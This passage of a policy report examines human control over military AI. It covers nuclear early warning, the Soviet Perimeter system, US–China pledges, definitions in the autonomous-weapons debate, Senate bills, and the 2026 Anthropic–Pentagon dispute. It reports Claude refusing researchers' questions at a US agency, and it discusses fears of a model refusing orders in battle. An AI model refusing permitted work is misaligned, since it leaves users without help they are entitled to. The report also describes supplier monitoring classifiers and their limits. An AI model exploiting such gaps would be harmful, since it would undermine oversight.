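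AI could also make warnings more reliable. Agahi suggests using it to spot sensor readings that point to broken equipment, which might help with faults like the one in June 1980. She also reports that a Pentagon unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts might miss. This is risky because officers in 1979 and 1980 caught the errors by comparing a display with separate sensors. If one program merges all the sources, several sources may appear to confirm an error that the program itself made.

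It is unclear how far any of this has gone. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces calling AI "integral" to his command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026) say nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work at the Pentagon, although work on NC3 cybersecurity continues. Both accounts can be true, because a nuclear command can use AI to analyse data without putting it into the warning system itself.

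### Perimeter as a test

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, came closer to automating a nuclear launch than any other publicly known system. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the links to the leadership still worked. Officers in a bunker would receive authority to fire the rockets that transmitted launch orders only if there were explosions and the links were dead. Designers considered a version without the officers, but by these accounts the leadership did not adopt it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in operation.

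Perimeter passes the Biden–Xi test fairly easily, because the officers decide whether to fire and the leaders decided earlier to give them that power. Even the version without officers might pass on a generous reading. A defence minister could say that the leader made the decision when he switched the system on, much as an officer who releases a loitering munition has decided to attack whatever it finds. If that reading is acceptable, the wording permits a machine to launch by itself after the leader has died, which makes it a weaker commitment than it appears to be.

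The 2022 wording is harder for Perimeter to satisfy. Its officers would learn from the system's own sensors that the war had begun, and they could not call Moscow to check, because loss of contact with Moscow is one of the conditions for launch. After they fired the rockets, radio signals would launch the missiles without help from the silo crews. On a strict reading, machines would have carried out critical actions both before and after the human choice. Perimeter fits Russia's 2026 promise of strict control at the highest level only if switching the system on beforehand counts as control.

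The Soviet system looked for physical signs of explosions. An AI version might instead infer an attack from patterns in data, which would be far more dangerous because a wrong inference could start a war. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, calls AI for automated retaliation "highly risky" and advises states to avoid it.

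### American and Chinese talks since September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the September meeting included the line that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In its own account, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither comes with enforcement or verification. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to the outlet's 11 November report that the dialogue had begun.

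After Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that under the leaders' agreement people should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons but is a weaker commitment, because a person can be "involved" in a decision that the machine "makes", and he did not say which actions are major. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

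The incident channel may be more useful than the new wording. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If an AI agent strayed into a Chinese command network, an early call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack.

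### Why nobody can check

Arms control has mostly dealt with things inspectors or satellites can count. Kimball proposes freezing strategic launchers, of which the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, partly because states could verify a freeze from a distance. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a program confirmed a warning. An inspector in the bunker would also learn little, because operators could change the software's settings after the visit. Letting inspectors study the software closely might also show a rival how to deceive or disable it, so no government is likely to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no means of verifying one another's human control.

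A government cannot fully check its own pledge either. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation captures the whole of nuclear command, control and communications in a real crisis. An exercise can show that officers have a veto, but not whether they would use it if missiles appeared to be on the way.

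This matters less for the launch decision itself, because leaders have their own reasons not to hand it over. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine. Perimeter partly supports this, since even Soviet leaders who feared for their lives kept officers in the system. Governments would be much more tempted to cheat in early warning, where faster software might save a leader some of the few minutes available. So the promises that rivals can most easily believe are mostly ones that governments would have kept anyway.

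### Talks, firebreaks and a treaty

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks, build automated "firebreaks" into their command systems and, ideally, sign a binding agreement. Talks are the easiest to start, because officials can discuss definitions without revealing how their systems work. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that Washington and Beijing cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* also reports his call to bar AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Agreeing on which steps in a missile warning are "critical" would be at least as useful.

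A firebreak blocks any move towards nuclear use unless a person approves it. Kimball's main example is keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority. This is a good idea, and a state can do it for its own safety without trusting anyone else. But it would not have prevented the scare of 1979, when Brzezinski received the false warning by telephone. Kimball also wants to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, including during a war. That would protect the list of options a president sees, but planners would have to give up speed when they most want it, and a rival could not tell whether they had complied.

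A binding agreement would be harder to abandon quietly. Kimball notes that the sentence about informing and executing appeared in a 2023 State Department draft declaration on military AI but not in the published version. He also wants governments to report regularly to a group of government experts, and his September editorial calls for independent audits. Governments could keep their reports general and reveal little, but serious audits would face the same secrecy as inspections.

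*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that there is more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many related subjects. It also casts doubt on whether the old treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The three might well sign a treaty that repeated the Biden–Xi sentence, but it would require almost no change to their warning systems. A voluntary exchange on what counts as a critical action would have less legal force but would probably do more good.

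## What states accept for other weapons, and what they dispute

Almost all governments accept that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that people must answer for breaking it. They dispute how much a person has to do before such a weapon fires, and whether a treaty should spell that out. The wording matters because a weapon can meet one standard and fail another. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners and many other governments want "meaningful human control". Diplomats in Geneva have settled for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

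### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgement, but doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is a reasonable defence, since a warship under missile attack and a drone hunting for vehicles in a town need different rules.

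The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate by itself. The officer who sends a loitering munition over the town to look for launcher transporters could therefore comply without seeing what it hits. A Pentagon official claims, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong if it means a person selects every target, because much of the directive concerns how to approve weapons that select their own targets.

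The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, which is considerably more demanding than the vague phrase suggests. An autonomous weapon normally needs three approvals before formal development and three more before troops can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds, and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition take part in one each. In the first round, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They also consider the risk to anything that isn't a target. In the second round, they need a finished legal review and evidence from demonstrations that the controls and training let people exercise judgement.

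Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review. These weapons attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so the exemption depends heavily on how large a group can be. Under the directive, a group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank, so a munition set to hit anything shaped like a launcher transporter would need the review. This rule is stricter than Just Security suggests when it calls the limit unclear. Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. The commander chose the formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones may attack its tanks one by one.

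Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire at objects, not people.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review at the request of one of the officials who would have carried it out. The requirement for human judgement still applies, but no senior official has to check in advance that the weapon meets it. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. This won't keep a bad weapon off the battlefield, but it should discourage officials from using waivers routinely.

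The directive also excludes all "cyberspace capabilities". The Pentagon would normally need all six approvals to destroy an enemy radar with an autonomous attack drone, but none of them to disable the same radar with a program that moves through the enemy's network on its own. Other rules might still apply to the program. The exclusion made more sense when such programs could do little by themselves.

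On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published. An earlier law requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change, so Congress should hear of one even if the public doesn't. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS he worried that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should put the human role into law.

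### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 critique of British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would remain under human control. The group asked what that control would consist of, and called for meaningful control over every individual attack. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The demand thus applied to attacks that people approve without understanding them, as well as to machines that need no approval.

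The best-known attempt to define it comes from two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They build on a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. They propose two conditions for a system, by which they mean the people and organisations involved as well as the machine:

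- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

The workshop strike fails the first condition, because it went ahead after civilians had replaced the launchers. It may also fail the second, because the commander accepted responsibility without knowing how old her information was. By contrast, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet both conditions, if it reliably avoids firing at airliners and the captain who switches it on understands its weaknesses. So having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

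This is the most useful idea in the argument over phrases, because it makes control depend on whether the outcome would change if the facts did. But it is hard to turn into a rule, because the two sides in a war will disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and no test can cover every way the facts might change. Tracing also requires much less than Article 36 wanted for each attack, since it needs only one suitable person, who might be an engineer thousands of miles away.

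Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and any that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The United States has long resisted the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because "control" can suggest that a person must steer the weapon the whole way. American diplomats have pointed out in Geneva that more manual control can produce worse results. A pilot decides when to release an unguided bomb, but a guided missile is more likely to hit the intended target. This is a good objection to equating control with manual steering, but not to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test, by which the missile may be under better control than the bomb.

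### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The draft text combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners use. It describes both as "context-appropriate", so each government can argue about how much of either a given weapon needs.

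The measures attached to the phrase are more useful than the phrase itself. The versions of the draft that the expert group's chair circulated in 2025 included limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. They also covered operator training, steps to reduce automation bias, and mechanisms for a weapon to destroy or deactivate itself. The group reached consensus on elements of an instrument in September 2026, but left open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

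A commander can check most of these limits before an attack. The limits might allow the loitering munition to search one industrial district for two hours and attack only launcher transporters. If it mistook a timber lorry for a launcher, it would still kill the driver. The limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make in one flight, but they don't make it better at identifying targets.

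They would also have done little to prevent an attack that Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, killing three civilians. A New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software then chose the exact target, apparently propane tanks. The operators had already confined the attack to one small place. If it was an ordinary petrol station, the worst decision was to send a drone there at all. A person made that decision, and existing law already forbade it.

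### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty can fairly cite cases like this one. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. Its complaint about undefined terms applies to all three phrases. The United States also stresses that the law already binds everyone who uses these weapons, and it has preferred national rules and voluntary good practice to new prohibitions. A treaty written now might ban systems that later turn out to spare civilians.

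Israel has argued in Geneva that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, when they design it, test it, plan a mission and decide to launch. On this view, a rule covering only the last few seconds before a strike would leave out most of the human involvement. Israel also expects some autonomous weapons to be more accurate than the alternatives. It has an interest in keeping its automated rocket defences, but supporters of a treaty mostly want to ban other weapons, such as those that target people.

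The argument from existing law is the hardest to answer, because a new rule would add nothing if commanders already had to take all the same precautions. But the duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify whether a weapon may search unsupervised for two hours or for two days. General law also applied to mines and blinding lasers, and states still wrote protocols for them because they wanted clearer limits. The objection about accuracy is a good reason to draft a treaty narrowly and exempt missile defence, but not to reject a treaty altogether.

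Both camps are also following their interests. Countries that build advanced autonomous weapons would give up the most under a treaty, while many of the countries demanding one have few such weapons.

### The votes in New York and Geneva

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews reports that the ICRC counts 163 states that support that call. The committee's resolutions aren't binding, so a government can support one without changing its weapons. The United States voted for the first resolution on the subject in 2023, but against one in 2025.

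The Geneva convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those 163 states have no say there. It works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Before its review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

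The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Its compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

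Nakamitsu has a point, because the parties have agreed to write an instrument after more than ten years of talks. But the opponents gave up very little, because they can still refuse a binding text in 2028. Supporters could move to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, or negotiate among themselves, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that ban and would probably not join this one either, but it could still discourage other countries from buying such weapons.

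### What the Senate has tried to define

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee tried to settle by law what the Pentagon had left open, by adding provisions on AI and autonomous weapons to the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

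NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't say in detail what human judgement would look like, while Liang describes the bill as an attempt to do so. Both are partly right, because the committee listed things that a machine must have, such as a log and a way to stop it, but did not decide how much time a person needs, or what she must know, before she lets an attack continue. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) likewise explains human judgement as the ability to monitor a system, detect unintended behaviour and switch it off, which describes a human on the loop.

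The committee took most of its language from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced days earlier. Their bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels describe how dangerous a malfunction would be, and the definition doesn't include what a person must do at either level.

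The Coons–Reed bill would also make the review process less demanding in one respect. Each round of review now requires three approvals. Under the bill, the under secretary for research would verify each weapon instead, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objects within 30 days. This is defensible if the tests are good, but the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check how these systems perform in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

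The House version of the defence bill would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking similar issues into account. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that members of both parties have separately proposed writing human oversight into federal law, with an exemption for missile defence.

None of the Senate provisions is law yet. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to open debate had received 50 votes to 46 but failed because it needed 60. Committee staff then began negotiating a compromise, and the final votes were still to come in early December. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate committee, since the Democrats won both chambers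 in November, so the provisions would probably come back.

### Software that only recommends

Most of these rules would not have applied to the workshop strike. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the program that labelled the trucks and the one that ranked the target would not need senior review. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, but in this strike an aircrew dropped the bomb. The general law of armed conflict would still apply, but nobody would have to show that the commander could tell how old her pictures were.

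The gap matters because armed forces already use AI heavily at these earlier steps. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI automates or advises on steps in an attack before anyone fires a weapon. NOTUS reports that American forces hit an Iranian girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Reviewing only the weapon would not have caught that kind of mistake.

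The narrow scope spares senior officials from having to approve every routine tool used to plan an attack, such as mapping software and spreadsheets. A better rule would still exempt those tools but require review of any software that identifies, ranks or proposes targets.

The U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed would partly do this, because it covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this includes the ranking program. Even if the bill does cover the program, it might not put it in the higher risk level. AI software goes into that level if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely damage the mission. The test does not include civilian deaths, although the bill gives reducing them as a purpose of the classification.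 A program that proposes buildings to bomb might therefore be put in a lower level than one that reads soldiers' medical records.

The international summits on military AI cover all military uses of the technology. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024. At the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on human responsibility and clear chains of command, according to Reuters. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States.

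## What AI companies require of military customers

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can set their own conditions, including for programs that label trucks or rank targets, which most official rules don't cover. In 2026 the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, after Anthropic refused to drop two such conditions, one of which banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare".

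### What a supplier can see and control

AI companies usually set their requirements in a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with a model. Suppose the maker of the ranking program in the workshop strike bans its use unless a commander approves each target. An officer who sends the program's list straight to the aircrews has broken the contract, but the program still works, and its maker may never find out.

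Other tools depend less on the customer's honesty. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program, called a classifier, that screens requests and may block them. It can also insist on keeping the model in a data centre, send its own engineers to work with the customer, or stop supplying the model.

Anthropic had few of these tools for its military models. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the company's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". She found that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work. A monitoring program scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model after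 delivering it. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

If an officer had let Claude choose targets with nobody checking, Anthropic would probably have heard about it from a contractor or the press, if at all. Asking how the military used Claude was also risky. The Pentagon's case against the company included one executive's remarks to a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials that the company did not object to that use.

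OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claims to have more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service with safety software that OpenAI runs itself, including classifiers to verify that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the company also promises that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop". This apparently means engineers and safety researchers take part in the deployment, not that anyone at OpenAI approves strikes.

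Keeping the model in the cloud limits its use in drones that must find targets after an enemy has jammed their radio links. But it would make no difference to the workshop strike, because a data centre can rank targets and send the list to headquarters. A classifier might detect a request to rank buildings for bombing, but it could not detect how long the commander then spent studying the list.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

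American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Officials say the company had given them 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

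Anthropic's main reason for the weapons ban was reliability. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the military. His objection to surveillance was that AI made possible kinds of spying that existing law did not anticipate. The reliability argument would not rule out autonomous weapons once models improve, but Anthropic also told the California court that giving up its limits would contradict its values.

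The Pentagon answered that the law already sets the limits and that the government decides how to fight within them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes his order as also calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He added that Raytheon doesn't tell the armed forces how to use its missiles. If Anthropic did not give in by the afternoon of 27 February, he threatened to either ban it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to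 national security and the second as essential.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether the company wanted a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. That would have put a company employee in the loop, and a crew with seconds to stop a missile would have no time to call. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that the company never sought such a role. In testimony quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, she cited a clause it had offered that disclaimed "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Both accounts could be true, because a commander may see a veto in what the company considers a flexible offer to discuss exceptions.

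### The ban and the strikes on Iran

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

Within hours of President Trump's ban on Anthropic, the United States launched a major air attack on Iran using Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The command declined to comment on the systems it was using.

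Nothing in that report suggests the military broke Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, because software can identify targets while people still decide whether to attack them. The rule would also have allowed Claude to label the trucks and rank the workshop, as long as a commander signed the order. So even the strictest supplier did not require a careful human check of each recommendation.

Negotiations continued. On 2 March, Michael signed a memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

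### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, but by the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

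However, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that that law covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person", and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot reach the model afterwards.

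According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. That evidence is thin. The refusals in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the Pentagon also feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and that worry is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse some requests may also refuse the wrong ones. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by testing the model first, though no test covers every order an officer might give in a war.

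On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

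In the meantime the ban stands. Pentagon officials say they have replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that used it, including Maven, which analyses intelligence and suggests targets. The National Security Agency may still use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, experimentally to look for weaknesses in computer networks. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (covered in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that its terms forbid "battlefield management" and weapons development. That seems inconsistent with the two limits left in the negotiations, unless he meant the stricter policy for commercial customers.

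### What the published terms require

OpenAI has published both a general promise and a contract clause, and the promise is much stronger. The promise, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and forbids using it to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Similarly, the clause requires a person to approve other high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already do.

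| Terms | Rule on autonomous weapons | Must a person approve each target? | Goes beyond existing rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military usage policy | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's public promise | No use to direct such weapons | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's contract clause | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | Only if existing rules require it | No |
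| The Pentagon's standard term | "Any lawful use" | Only if existing rules require it | No |

None of these terms clearly requires a person to approve each target. Anthropic's ban comes closest, but Amodei reportedly said he objected to weapons that human oversight did not ultimately control. The ban might therefore allow a drone whose operator monitors it and can intervene but doesn't approve each target.

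The wording of OpenAI's clause matters because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require approval of each shot and is due for revision. OpenAI maintains that its contract locks in the current rules. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. The contract cites the directive by date, which supports OpenAI's reading, but its sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that a looser policy loosens the clause too.

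Google and xAI do not appear to have published their military contract clauses. Hegseth's order covers every AI contract, and he said other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns, so Google's and xAI's terms probably add little to existing law. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to offer the Pentagon their AI technology, and their terms may also add little.

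### Whether a company should set the limits

In a brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump, argued that people accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not Amodei. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. In practice, if ten suppliers each set their own conditions, an officer would also have to remember which uses are banned for each program.

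Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company which declares its product unfit for a task isn't deciding how to fight. The comparison with Raytheon is weaker than it looks, because Raytheon designs and tests a missile for a known purpose, whereas customers can use a general-purpose model in ways nobody has tested. The maker often knows best how such a model fails, but it knows much less about how the model performs in war if it can't see the Pentagon's prompts.

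A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sound rule about blame, but it doesn't help an operator who doesn't know how often the software is wrong. A contract could require the supplier to disclose known error rates and the conditions in which it measured them. Disclosure would help the commander more than a promise to keep her in the loop, and it wouldn't give the supplier a veto.

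The Pentagon can fairly refuse to buy a model whose conditions it dislikes. It is much harder to defend Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence, and Lin found he had no legal power to do so. The appeals ruling is narrower but could still discourage other companies from setting limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

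Company terms are a poor substitute for legislation. They differ between suppliers, outsiders can rarely check them, and the Pentagon can avoid them by choosing a supplier with looser terms.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic risked far more than its $200 million agreement. It told the court that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Taking that risk makes its objections more believable, although it also benefits commercially from a reputation for safety. Its wider business still did well enough for its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

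OpenAI and xAI gained from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, reaching agreements for classified work as relations worsened. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just announced a Pentagon deal.

The Pentagon wants suppliers it can replace. Michael has said that relying too heavily on one company was a mistake, and an official claims that the department recently integrated a Google model within four days of its commercial release. Replacing Claude was slower and messier. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. The easier it becomes to replace a supplier, the less that supplier can achieve by threatening to leave, unless its competitors insist on the same conditions.

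## When there is too little time

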